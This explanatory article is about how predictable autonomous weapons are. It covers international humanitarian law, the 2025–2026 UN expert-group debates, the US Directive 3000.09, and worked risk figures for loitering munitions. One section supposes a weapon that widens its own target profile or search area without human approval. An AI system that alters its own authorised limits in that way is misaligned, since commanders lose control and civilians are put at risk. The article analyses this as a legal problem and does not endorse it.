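# Predictability of autonomous weapons, and systems that change their own task or rules of engagement

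## Autonomous weapons and what it means for one to be predictable

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage (apply force to) targets without human intervention. A person still decides to launch the weapon, and usually limits where it may operate and what it may attack, but nobody approves the individual strike. The commander who launches it cannot look at each target and hold fire, as a soldier with a rifle can, and so has to know beforehand how the weapon will act in situations that have not yet arisen. Predictability is how well the people responsible can foresee the weapon's behaviour and effects in the circumstances of its use. Foreseeing these is harder if the system can alter its own task, or the limits its users set for it, while operating.

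Such weapons have existed for a long time and can be simple. A landmine qualifies under the definition in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), because it goes off when something presses on it and no person picks the victim. The weapon may use artificial intelligence but doesn't have to. The definition excludes a drone that only navigates by itself, a missile that locks on to a target a person has already chosen, and software that only advises a human commander.

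### From activation to strike

Crude and complex autonomous weapons follow the same basic sequence. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, movement, shape, weight or a radio signal. The weapon compares those readings with a target profile, which is the set of sensor characteristics it treats as marking a target, and applies force when they match. Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, said that these weapons "fire themselves when triggered by their environment, not by the user".

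A warship's close-in weapon system, such as the American Phalanx, is a rapid-fire gun with its own radar. An anti-ship missile may leave the crew only seconds to respond, so in automatic mode the gun searches the sky, picks out objects that approach as an attacking missile would, and fires at them. The crew do not know which object will set it off or when, but they know that it will fire close to the ship, and they can stop it.

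The user of an Israeli Harpy has less information for predicting what it will do. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying bomb that circles over an area until it finds a target. Its seeker scans for emissions from air-defence radars, and when it detects a match, the munition dives on the source.

Suppose a commander launches ten loitering munitions to search a fixed area for one type of air-defence radar. She knows what kind of object they will attack. She doesn't know how many such radars are in the area, whether any will transmit, which crew will switch theirs on first, where that radar will be or who will be next to it. If none transmits, the munitions will attack nothing. They are designed to leave the choice of object, time and place to a later encounter.

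Armed forces have so far dealt with this mostly by limiting where and against what they use the weapons. According to the ICRC, they typically use them only against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places that have no civilians or from which they have excluded them. A human operator supervises almost all of the weapons in real time. Mines are the main exception, and they have killed and injured many civilians. But the ICRC also sees militaries relaxing these practices as they invest in swarms, bring AI into targeting and widen the range of targets and situations.

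### What counts as one of these weapons at the UN

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. They do so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works by consensus and uses the term "lethal autonomous weapon system", or LAWS. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025, provisionally describes a LAWS as an integrated system of one or more weapons and other technology that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening during those tasks. Despite the word "lethal", a system still fits the description if a particular use of it only damages objects or causes injury.

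The group revised the wording before adopting its final report on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, put the agreed reading on record that day. Under that reading, the characterisation depends on what a system is capable of doing, not on the purpose for which it was designed. He also distinguished two cases. If the people planning an attack have themselves determined a particular group of targets, such as one formation they have identified, they have chosen the targets. If they have named only a class of objects, and the system determines which members of that class to engage, that does not take the system outside the characterisation. The ten munitions above belong to the second case, because the commander named only a type of radar and left the munitions to determine which radars to engage.

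Delegates cared about this line for reasons that bear on predictability. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) transcript, Bangladesh argues that human control should extend to specific targets, not just to a category of target, partly because this makes unintended engagements less likely. Ireland worries that the operator's original assessment of the target degrades the longer a system operates and the further it ranges. That seems right, and it applies even when a person picked the target at the outset.

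None of this is binding law. The experts agreed on elements of a possible instrument without deciding what kind of instrument it would be. The CCW's review conference then gave them a further mandate for 2027 and 2028, which leaves the instrument's legal form open, as the Turkish news outlet Anews reported.

### The law, the profile and the orders

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, already sets binding rules for the use of autonomous weapons. Three of its principles matter most here. Distinction requires the parties to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack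 require those who plan or decide on an attack to take feasible steps to verify the target and spare civilians. Each principle requires a person to judge what an attack will do, and with an autonomous weapon they have to do so before the weapon has found a target.

A target profile lists features that a sensor can measure, but a target's legal status often depends on facts that no sensor measures. The British organisation Article 36 points out in *Targeting people* (2019) that detecting a firearm, even combined with data on clothing, gestures and location, would not be enough to establish that the person handling it is a valid target. Hunters and police officers also carry firearms. Air-defence radars are an easier case, because a military radar is a military objective by its nature and will probably still be one an hour after the weapon is launched. But even a perfect match with the profile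 gives the commander no information about whether an ambulance is parked next to the radar.

So users add further limits, called mission parameters, for each use of the weapon: its task, target profile, area, time, number of engagements and conditions for attack. (A 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, summarised by the military-education site Grounded Curiosity, uses the phrase "parameters of use".) For the ten munitions, the parameters might limit the search to a specified rectangle and number of minutes, and allow each munition one attack.

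Rules of engagement are a military authority's orders on when, where and against whom force may be used, and they may be stricter than the law. For example, a headquarters might forbid any attack within a kilometre of a hospital, including attacks that IHL would permit. Officers write such orders for people to interpret, so the munition can follow this one only if someone turns it into a parameter, such as no-attack circles on a map. An order to hold fire "if the situation seems doubtful" is much harder to convert.

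### Four properties that are easy to confuse

The word "predictable" is often used to mean several different things. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), a study for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), usefully separates the demand that a system do what people expect of it from the demand that it do so for intelligible reasons. A weapon can meet one demand and fail the other. For weapons, it helps to distinguish further between predictable behaviour, predictable effects, reliability and understanding.

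A weapon's behaviour is what it does, and its effects are what it destroys and whom it hurts as a result. Either can be predictable without the other. Suppose a munition varies its search route at random so that enemy gunners cannot ambush it. Its path is unpredictable, but if it is searching an otherwise empty stretch of sea for one known warship, it is easy to foresee what it might hit. Another munition might fly a fixed route and always dive on the first matching signal. Its behaviour is simple to describe, but its effects depend entirely on where that signal comes from.

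Reliability is how consistently a weapon performs its intended function under stated conditions. The ICRC lists what an autonomous weapon's performance depends on: whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, whether the sensor detects accurately, whether the software or fuse triggers properly, and whether the strike lands where it should. Engineers can test and improve the last three. If each works 95 times in 100 and the failures are independent, all three work about 86 times in 100 (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). If the profile is badly chosen, better engineering only makes the weapon strike the wrong things more consistently.

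A weapon can therefore be highly reliable and still have quite unpredictable effects. In the clearest case, a landmine's pressure fuse may work as designed every time, but nobody can say whether a soldier, a farmer or a child will step on it. The radar munition has a milder form of the same problem, because it may strike every signal that matches its profile without a technical fault, while nobody knows what will match. This is presumably why the ICRC (2026), in its August working paper for the expert group, uses both words when it calls for weapons to be "adequately predictable and reliable".

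Conversely, a random process can have predictable effects. A gunner can't predict to the metre where the next artillery shell will land, because small differences in propellant, wind and barrel wear scatter shells around the aiming point. But the scatter has a stable pattern. In a simplified model, shells spread evenly in all directions following a bell curve. If half of them land within a radius *R* of the aiming point, the share landing within *k* times that radius is 1 − 2^(−*k*²). When *R* is 50 metres, about 94% of shells land within 100 metres and 99.8% within 150. Real guns scatter shells more along the line of fire than across it, which complicates the formula, but a commander can still say with some confidence which buildings are at risk.

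Swarms are groups of weapons that coordinate with each other and may behave in ways that nobody programmed into any single member. People can predict a swarm's performance only through probability distributions tied to the conditions they expect it to meet, and the ICRC finds it difficult to accept that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. Gunners have always relied on probability, so probability alone can't be the objection. But artillery crews can measure their distribution on a firing range, and it changes in known ways with distance and weather. A swarm's distribution depends on everything the swarm might encounter, including an enemy who wants it to fail.

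Understanding, the fourth property, is knowing why the system acted. It too can vary independently of the others. Anyone can understand how a pressure fuse works without knowing who will step on the mine. An image classifier built by machine learning might identify a vehicle correctly in thousands of trials although its engineers cannot say which features it relies on. Article 36 has argued that users without sufficient understanding of a system will lose predictability, and the argument is strongest when conditions change. A good record supports predictions about conditions like those of the trials. If the classifier was really responding to the desert background behind the vehicles, its record will be a poor guide to its performance in a forest, and only someone who understood what it was responding to could have warned of this.

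### Where the uncertainty comes from

Software is one source of unpredictability. A system that has learned from data can fail when it meets inputs unlike that data, and its developers cannot list all such inputs beforehand. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, warns that autonomous systems may not perform in real use as they did in testing, and that they are liable to failures that are inevitable and impossible to anticipate. Still, testers may well be able to establish that a system does badly in fog or near power lines, even if they can't predict exactly when it will fail in those conditions. But they can't promise that they have found every such weakness.

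The environment can also make a weapon less predictable, even when its software works just as it did in the laboratory. Suppose the munitions' seeker recognises 99% of the radars it is meant to find and wrongly matches 1% of other transmitters. In an area with ten of the right radars and ten other transmitters, it will produce on average 9.9 correct matches and 0.1 false ones. In an area with ten of the right radars and a thousand other transmitters, the same seeker will produce on average 9.9 correct matches and ten false ones, so about half of its matches will be wrong even though the weapon has not changed. The ICRC (2019) told the expert group that uncertainty about target, time and place grows as the environment or the task becomes more complex, and as the weapon gains freedom of action in time and space.

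An adversary can also make an autonomous weapon less predictable, a problem civilian engineers seldom face in this form. An enemy who learns what the target profile contains can set up a decoy that matches it, or change a real radar's signal so that it no longer does. The enemy can also jam, spoof or hack the system. The ICRC adds unforeseen interactions with other weapons, including the enemy's own, and concludes that autonomous weapons are inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. A failure that occurred once in a thousand trials may occur every time in combat, because a competent enemy, unlike the weather, seeks out the conditions in which a sensor fails.

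### An error and a change of limits

All of these can produce errors, which depart from the weapon's limits but do not change them. If one of the ten munitions mistakes a civilian weather radar for the military type and destroys it, the target profile still describes the military radar. Investigators can compare the strike with the profile, see the mismatch and look for the cause.

A self-made change is a change to the task, goal, mission parameters or engagement rules that the system makes without new human approval. Suppose the munitions search for an hour and find nothing, and the system then widens the target profile to include other kinds of radar. It destroys the same weather radar, but the strike now fits the profile in force at the time, and by that standard the weapon has worked correctly. Not everything a system does by itself is a self-made change. In a statement to the expert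 group on 4 September 2026, transcribed by the United Nations, Türkiye put in a separate category the functions, such as navigation, that a system performs by itself within mission parameters a human has already authorised. A munition that picks its own route across the rectangle stays within the limits its commander set, but if it redraws the rectangle, it changes the limits on which she based every forecast she made before launch.

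## The rules on predictable effects

A commander who launches an autonomous weapon is responsible for its effects under rules that states wrote with human attackers in mind. The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and has more than 170 parties. Article 51(4) prohibits indiscriminate attacks, and Article 57 lists the precautions an attacker must take. The United States and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but the ban on indiscriminate attacks and the basic duties of precaution are also customary law, which binds states whatever treaties they have joined.

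### Attacks with effects nobody can limit

Under Article 51(4), an attack is indiscriminate if the attacker does not direct it at a specific military objective. It is also indiscriminate if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one, such as a rocket so inaccurate that it might land anywhere in a city. The article also covers any weapon "the effects of which cannot be limited as required by this Protocol". The standard example is a contagious biological agent, which will spread from soldiers to civilians however carefully the attacker releases it. All these attacks are liable to strike soldiers and civilians without distinction.

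The ICRC (2026), in its position paper, treats autonomous weapons like any other weapons, so the existing prohibition already covers them, though applying it is less simple. The commander of the ten loitering munitions has directed them at a military objective in the sense that they will dive only on a signal she has specified. Whether she has directed them at a *specific* objective is more open to dispute, since she named a type of radar and no particular one. Her case is stronger if she has intelligence giving her reason to think that nothing else in the area sends out that signal, rather than just an assumption. Whether she can limit the effects depends largely on things the munition's designer doesn't control, above all who is near the radars.

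Article 57 sets out duties of precaution and proportionality before and during an attack. Those who plan or decide on an attack must verify the target, weigh the expected harm, and take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians. They must also call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that the target isn't a military objective or that civilians would suffer excessive harm. One of the CCW's protocols defines "feasible" as practicable in all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military, so the law doesn't require certainty.

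The duty to cancel an attack is hard to apply to a weapon that searches for targets by itself. If a munition has no data link, no operator can see an ambulance park beside the radar or call the munition off. It seems too convenient to argue that the duty never arises in that case because nothing "becomes apparent" to a person. The commander also had a duty to choose her weapon with a view to sparing civilians, and her choice is hard to defend if she could have used a munition that had a working abort command, with little military disadvantage.

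### Why the law does not use the word "predictable"

Article 51 refers to harm that "may be expected" and to the military advantage "anticipated", and Article 57 repeats both terms. Neither article uses the word "predictable". "Expected" and "anticipated" describe what a person foresees, so the law tests the attacker's judgement and sets no technical standard for the machine. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia tried the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo. It asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties.

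An erratic weapon can therefore be lawful to use, as with the munition that searches an empty sea by random routes. A dependable weapon can be unlawful to use, because a commander who knows nothing about a district can't justify launching a weapon into it by citing an excellent test record.

The law sets no numerical standard for how accurate the forecast must be. Suppose one launch in a hundred hits a crowded market and kills fifty people, while the other ninety-nine harm no civilians. The average is half a civilian death per launch, which a commander might well accept in order to destroy an important radar. But any single launch will kill either fifty civilians or none, and the phrase "may be expected" does not settle how much weight she must give to the rare disaster. If the designer can't tell her whether the risk is one in a hundred or one in five, she has no usable estimate of civilian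 harm to weigh against the military advantage.

These rules depend on predictability, though they don't mention it. A commander can't judge whether the expected harm is excessive unless she has grounds for predicting it. She gets many of those grounds from the people who built and tested the weapon, although Articles 51 and 57 impose no duties on them directly. Article 36 of the protocol requires the state to review the legality of new weapons, but no article specifies which test results would be good enough.

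### The Geneva drafts

Some states wanted to fill that gap with an instrument under the CCW. The expert group's draft of 18 December 2025 would prohibit the use of lethal autonomous weapon systems "if their effects in attack cannot be anticipated and limited", as IHL requires in the circumstances of use. Article 51(4) refers only to limiting effects, so the draft made the need for foresight explicit. Because the test depends on the circumstances, the same munition could meet it over open water but not over a town.

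The added word probably didn't change much, because the draft demanded only the foresight that IHL already requires. If the commander confines her munitions to an area that she has good reason to think is empty of civilians, she still can't say which radar they will hit, but she can anticipate everything that matters legally. A separate recommendation, worded with "should" instead of "must", was that states ensure that the people responsible for a system's use can adequately anticipate and control its effects. The GGE on LAWS had reached only provisional agreement on any of this, on the understanding that no part was final until all of it was agreed.

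The December draft did not contain the words predictability, reliability, traceability or explainability. They returned in the draft report that the chair, Robert in den Bosch, circulated in July 2026. An earlier version had evidently included them, since France and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots both welcomed their return. Traceability is roughly the ability to reconstruct how a system came to act as it did, and explainability is roughly the ability to give reasons for its outputs that a person can follow.

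According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the July draft applied the four requirements to the operation and functioning of these systems. The chair then suggested extending the requirements to the weapon's effects and removing the qualifier "adequate", which some delegations found ambiguous. Removing the qualifier created a new problem.

### The dispute over four words

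The delegations argued about the paragraph on 2 September 2026, with two days left. Russia objected that nobody had explained what the terms meant or how states would apply them, according to the United Nations transcript of the morning session. Its delegate offered to work on definitions but would not agree to include the terms without them. The United Arab Emirates also pointed out that the group had no agreed technical or legal definition of predictability, traceability or explainability. India was willing to work with "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "explainable" and "traceable", because it didn't know what a weapon's designers would have to do to meet those requirements.

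The complaint had some merit, since even supporters of the words used them differently. The chair told Türkiye that the group had introduced terms such as traceability because it is difficult to establish individual accountability for what an autonomous weapon does. That afternoon the British delegate argued, according to the United Nations transcript, that "traceable" generally refers to reconstructing the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, not to tracing a weapon back to an accountable decision-maker. She thought this was so close to explainability that the text could do without it. She added that engineers and governments widely used the terms predictable, explainable and traceable, but that none had a distinct legal meaning. The lack of a definition is a better reason to write one than to delete the requirement.

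Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the four words, explaining what each was for. The draft called for people to determine, on the basis of anticipated effects, that using a system would comply with IHL. They need predictability to anticipate how the system will behave, and reliability because their forecast is useful only if the system behaves that way consistently. Other paragraphs required individual accountability and effective investigation after an incident, and Pakistan argued that neither was possible without traceability and explainability. Brazil grouped the words in the same way, deriving predictability and reliability from the existing duty to anticipate and limit effects, and traceability and explainability from the need for accountability.

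If one of the ten munitions destroys a civilian weather radar, its test record may show that seekers of this type confuse the two signals about once in two hundred encounters. The commander needed that information about predictability and reliability before launch. Afterwards, an investigator needs to know which signal this munition received and which stored profile it matched, and only a log can preserve those facts. A weapon could easily come with one kind of evidence and lack the other, so Pakistan was right on this point.

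The United States objected more fundamentally. Its delegate denied that IHL contained any abstract duty to understand a weapon system, and wanted each requirement tied to the existing rules on attacks. Her delegation proposed alternative wording that would have states test systems to assess their *reliability* and omitted the other three words. She also opposed the separate prohibition on using weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate and limit, saying the United States could work with both concepts but would not support "creating a new prohibition that is already covered by existing prohibitions".

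If the prohibition is a duplicate, repeating it does little harm. The American worry makes more sense as one about interpretation. Lawyers tend to assume that a new rule in new words adds something, and later readers might interpret it as setting a standard the United States never accepted. The ICRC, however, pointed to a precedent in the convention itself. Amended Protocol II, on mines and booby traps, has one article that restates general rules for all weapons and several others that add specific restrictions on mines. Ireland noted that the protocol also includes engineering parameters. For example, no more than one in ten anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or artillery may fail to destroy itself within 30 days. States have therefore already written a numerical reliability standard into a CCW protocol, though for a far simpler autonomous weapon.

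Other delegations accepted the words but feared they now demanded too much. Türkiye argued that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn, or for any complex system, and asked to restore "adequately". France, Australia and Singapore wanted "adequately" or "sufficiently", and the United Kingdom proposed "sufficiently". France added that total explainability might be neither possible nor necessary. These delegations were surely right that nobody can guarantee how a complex weapon will behave in war, but "adequately" leaves open who decides what is adequate, and for what kind of attack. Ukraine, the only one of these states then fighting a full-scale war, was less troubled. Its delegate thought the wording reflected common sense, because any responsible user would want a predictable and reliable weapon.

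### The ICRC's proposal to ban unpredictable weapons

The ICRC wants to go further than any of these drafts. Since May 2021 it has recommended that states expressly prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The prohibition would cover weapons that are unpredictable because of how they are designed or how they are used. The ICRC also recommends prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people and limiting the use of all other autonomous weapons.

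A user who doesn't know exactly what her weapon will strike can still comply with the law if she can foresee and limit the range of possible strikes. Otherwise she can't direct the attack or limit its effects, and Article 51(4) already forbids such attacks. In its August paper, the ICRC therefore said that the draft prohibition and the four requirements together put into practice the existing ban on indiscriminate weapons and attacks.

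This raises the question, also asked by the United States, of why a new rule is needed. One answer is that Article 51 applies to attacks, so the first person who has to consider it may be a commander who already has the weapon in her arsenal. A ban on *designing* unpredictable weapons would apply to engineers and procurement officials years earlier, when changing the weapon is still cheap. Legal reviews of new weapons are already supposed to catch such problems early, but reviewers have to work out for themselves how much uncertainty is too much.

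Supporters of the proposal also need to deal with the fact that predictability depends on where and how people use a weapon. A ban on a whole class of designs would have to specify the circumstances in which their effects are unpredictable, because almost any weapon is predictable in an empty desert but unpredictable in a crowded port. The ban on design would probably apply only to weapons whose effects nobody could foresee in any realistic use, leaving most cases to the ban on use. Russia rejects the whole approach. It told the United Nations preparatory meeting for the review conference that it saw no convincing case for new preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war.

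### What the September report kept

On 3 September the chair circulated a revised draft that still contained the disputed terms. According to that day's United Nations transcript, he acknowledged that some delegations did not see them as agreed terms of IHL, and he had added an explanation of what each required. He had also weakened the requirement slightly, so that states would ensure that people *can* understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations, since nobody can guarantee that they do. Switzerland called the draft a possible basis for agreement and warned that further deletions could put the whole package at risk.

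The adopted report lost all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, and to design and development and ethical considerations, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). A participant from the peace group Peacemomo, writing in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews, also found the first four terms gone. By the participant's account, states party to the convention spent the last day in talks closed to everyone else. The session ended in the early hours of 5 September. Human Rights Watch attributes the weakening of the text to certain states, including Russia and the United States. Austria later complained of last-minute changes by "a few delegations", which it did not name.

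The idea that someone must foresee a weapon's effects survived in different wording. When the chair presented the report the following week, he described a range of measures to reduce risk over a weapon's life, based on a requirement that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these systems in different circumstances. According to the report, "human beings need to exercise judgement to determine those measures necessary" for compliance with IHL, and they also need to carry them out in practice. Ireland and Norway had pressed for that sentence for days. It applies however a state chooses to exercise control, so it would be hard to reconcile with a commander simply trusting the machine.

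The prohibition that the United States had called duplicative also seems to have survived, perhaps in altered form. It was paragraph 32 of the drafts, and according to the UN transcript, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 in the closing session among those that still used the word "must". But Türkiye joined the consensus on the clear understanding that none of these elements created new legal obligations or altered existing ones. The non-binding report recommended that the review conference endorse the elements without prejudice to the result of future discussions.

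For a weapon's designer, the removal of the four words was mainly a lost opportunity, because the agreed text no longer lists properties that a supplier could demonstrate. It still calls for people to understand the weapon's effects. The commander's legal duties are unchanged, because they arise under Articles 51 and 57 and never depended on the expert group.

### The November mandate

The review conference met in Geneva in November 2026. In September, Human Rights Watch had counted 76 states that favoured moving to negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call for negotiations. But the convention requires consensus, so a majority can't outvote the rest, and the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement.

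Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported, citing the conference's president, that some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed on a mandate to "develop" one. The expert group has two years for the work and will also recommend the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and insisted that the possibility of a binding instrument was "still open". The UN Secretary-General had wanted one concluded by the end of 2026.

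The ICRC regretted the outcome and, according to Anews, repeated its call for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The new talks could restore the four words, perhaps with the definitions Russia asked for, or drop more of the remaining text. Until they finish, no CCW rule explicitly requires manufacturers to demonstrate predictability.

### The American directive

The more detailed demands on designers come from national rules. The best-known example is US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the department reissued in January 2023. It binds the department and the programmes that build weapons for it, but it isn't a law and doesn't bind other countries. Its central policy is that autonomous weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

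The directive sets out what a programme must demonstrate to meet the commander's need for a forecast. Engineers must verify the hardware and software, and testers must try the weapon under realistic conditions. They must show that it functions as anticipated against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. These include decoys and jamming, and a test range without them would not reveal how the weapon responds.

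The weapon must also complete its engagements within a timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. Suppose the ten munitions are authorised to attack for forty minutes, and in the thirty-ninth minute one of them detects a matching signal from a source two minutes' flight away. It must break off unless it can get further input from the operator. If the enemy is jamming the link, it must break off, and the programme should have tested how it responds when it detects a target late and the link is jammed.

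If a system changes after its initial operational testing, engineers test it again. This includes regression tests, which repeat earlier tests on the new version to check that existing features still work. Engineers also have to identify any new operating states the change has introduced. For the munitions, an update that improves the recognition of one radar could make the seeker worse at ignoring another, and testing only the improvement would not reveal this.

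Most autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development begins and again before fielding. The directive exempts some categories, such as supervised systems that defend bases and ships against attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but not the legal review. These requirements are stricter than anything the expert group agreed in September, but the government that imposed them can relax them.

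The 2023 directive helps explain the American position in Geneva. It requires AI in these weapons to conform to the department's ethical principles for AI, two of which are named "traceable" and "reliable". The United States was therefore willing to require of its own engineers some of the properties that it resisted as international commitments. An order of June 2026 called for a rewrite of the directive, and a new version could tighten or loosen any of the requirements on testing and engagement limits without another state's consent.

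## Setting the limits of an attack before launch

The American directive requires a weapon to keep to the time, area and other constraints that its commander intended, so she has to work out those constraints beforehand. She often starts from a vague aim. Suppose her headquarters wants aircraft to cross a stretch of the front tonight, and enemy air-defence radars are in the way. A loitering munition can act only on a stored signal, a set of coordinates, a clock and a few rules about when to dive, so she has to express the aim in those terms before launch.

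The limits also make the legal assessment manageable for the person launching the weapon. According to the ICRC, she must assess in advance every strike the weapon could make, whatever triggers it, over the whole area and period of operation, and allow for any relevant change she could reasonably foresee. The ICRC treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, though it acknowledges that views differ on this. If the ICRC is right, she must complete the whole assessment by launch, which she can do only if she has limited the possible strikes to a number that a person can think through.

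The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS listed similar limits. Under it, states should restrict the types of targets, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of engagements, keep the weapon within a defined perimeter, and ensure that they can deactivate it or that it disables itself. Human Rights Watch urged states to retain such restrictions in its 1 September statement to the experts, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The December draft gave no figures, so the commander and her superiors would set every value.

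### Six limits and how they fail

The target profile limits what can trigger a strike. A narrow profile matches few other objects, but an enemy who retunes his radar will escape it. Broadening the profile to catch the retuned radar also brings in more civilian transmitters. The profile fails when civilian objects also match it, which is much more likely for some targets than others. The ICRC expects that a merchant ship would seldom trigger a weapon built to recognise the sonar signature, shape and course of a military submarine. A weapon programmed to attack utility trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

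The ICRC would consider an attack on troop carriers indiscriminate if civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger the weapon. It would also consider an attack indiscriminate if the commander launched the weapon without knowing what else could trigger a strike. A commander attacking a radar therefore needs a survey of the other transmitters in the area as well as a good description of the radar.

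The area limits which objects the munitions can meet and which people may be near them. The munitions cannot attack a radar one kilometre outside the boundary, and an enemy who works out where the boundary runs can move outside it. The limit fails when the area's occupants change during the search. A rectangle that held only farmland when a drone photographed it in the morning may contain a column of refugees by the afternoon. The boundary restricts targets but does not contain blast, so a careful commander sets it back from the nearest village.

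Limiting how long a weapon can search reduces how much the situation can change between launch and strike. But a loitering munition is useful mainly because it can wait, and a short search gives up some of that advantage. A radar crew who know that the munitions last 90 minutes can keep the radar off for 90 minutes. The attacking commander may still get what she wanted, because a radar that is off can't guide missiles at aircraft. Even the shortest practical search leaves time for some changes, such as an ambulance arriving at the radar site, which takes only a few minutes.

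Limiting the number of engagements caps the total damage. A munition with one warhead has this cap built in. States wrote a similar limit into the Convention on Cluster Munitions, which, as the ICRC points out, exempts certain weapons from its ban only if they contain fewer than ten explosive submunitions, each designed to detect and engage a single object. If the area turns out to hold more radars than the cap allows, the attack will leave some of them intact. A cap shared by several munitions can also fail. If ten munitions may make four strikes between them, each must receive a signal when another strikes, and jamming can block that signal. Even a cap that works does not control which objects the munitions hit, so every permitted strike may be a mistake.

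Conditions for attack are extra tests that a munition applies after the profile has matched. They might require the signal to last 20 seconds, the source to be outside the no-attack circles around hospitals, or a camera to confirm the shape of a radar vehicle. Each test excludes some real targets, because a crew that transmits in ten-second bursts won't meet the 20-second condition and cloud can block the camera's view. A second test adds little if it makes the same mistake as the first. For example, a weather radar's signal and dish may both resemble those of a military radar. The ICRC says users need to know how darkness, weather and enemy countermeasures affect the sensors.

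The last set of limits determines when a munition ends its attack, for example when its time expires, when it receives a recall order or when it loses its data link. As early as 1907, states agreed that certain naval mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them. If a loitering munition ends its flight whenever it loses the link, however, the enemy can defeat it with a jammer. Stopping conditions also fail if the recall order doesn't arrive, if the self-destruct mechanism doesn't work, or if the munition comes down on somebody. In the ICRC's view, fitting a self-deactivation device doesn't by itself fulfil the commander's duty to take precautions. All six limits work only if the weapon stays within them in flight, and ensuring that it does is a separate engineering problem.

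### The radar example in numbers

This invented example shows how the limits combine. Ten munitions, each with one warhead, search a 20-by-20-kilometre square for 90 minutes. The square contains 20 civilian objects that resemble the target, such as weather radars, and each munition encounters each object once. The chance of a wrong attack at each encounter is one in 500, a rate that only testing could establish.

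If ten munitions each encounter 20 civilian objects, and their seekers correctly reject 499 out of 500, the expected number of wrong strikes is 200 × 0.002 = 0.4. A hundred such launches would therefore produce about 40. (The exact figure is slightly lower because a munition that has used its warhead can't strike again.) If the errors are independent, the chance of no wrong strikes is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%, which leaves the commander with a 33% chance of hitting at least one civilian object.

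Suppose she shrinks the area to 10 by 10 kilometres and it contains five such objects. There are now 50 encounters, the expected number of wrong strikes is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is about 10%.

However, the smaller square reduces her chances of a right strike as well as a wrong one. It covers a quarter of the old square, so if the enemy's radars could be anywhere in the old one, it will contain a quarter of them on average. The ratio of right to wrong strikes improves only if she has intelligence about where the radars are, or about which part of the area has few civilian transmitters.

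She can also lose the benefit of a smaller search area by leaving the other limits unchanged. If the munitions still fly for 90 minutes over a quarter of the area, each will pass each object about four times. If every pass carries a new 0.002 chance of error, the number of encounters returns to 200 and the risk of a wrong strike to 33%. To keep the benefit, she would have to cut the search to about 22 minutes or have the munitions ignore any object they have already rejected. She could also launch fewer munitions. If three munitions each meet five objects once, there are 15 encounters and the chance of a wrong strike is about 3%.

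### When all ten make the same mistake

The 33% figure assumes that each encounter is independent, so that one munition's mistake doesn't make the next one's more likely. That assumption is probably false, because all ten munitions carry the same sensor, software and stored profile. If one misidentifies a weather radar, the others may well do the same, since they differ only in small things such as angle of approach and electrical noise.

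In the extreme case of fully shared errors, either all ten munitions mistake a given civilian object for a target or none do. The chance of this mistake is still 0.002 per object, so with 20 objects, the chance that the area contains at least one that all ten munitions will attack is 1 − 0.998²⁰, or about 4%. The expected number of wrong strikes is still about 0.4 (ten strikes at a 4% chance). But the commander now has a 96% chance of no wrong strikes and a 4% chance of ten, whereas with independent errors she has a one-in-three chance of a mistake, usually a single strike.

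Ten munitions can all strike the same object only if they arrive together or the object still matches the target profile after the first hit. If the first warhead silences a transmitter, for example, that transmitter would not attract the other nine. But a flaw shared by the munitions may cause them to misidentify a whole model of transmitter, and they could then wrongly strike several sites.

Real weapons probably fall somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors, and the error rate alone doesn't show where. If errors are independent, halving the number of munitions cuts the chance of any wrong strike from 33% to 18%. If errors are fully shared, the chance stays at 4%, and halving the munitions only halves the number of wrong strikes when the error occurs. Reducing the number of look-alikes helps in both cases. With five instead of 20, the chance of ten wrong strikes from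 a shared error falls from 4% to about 1%.

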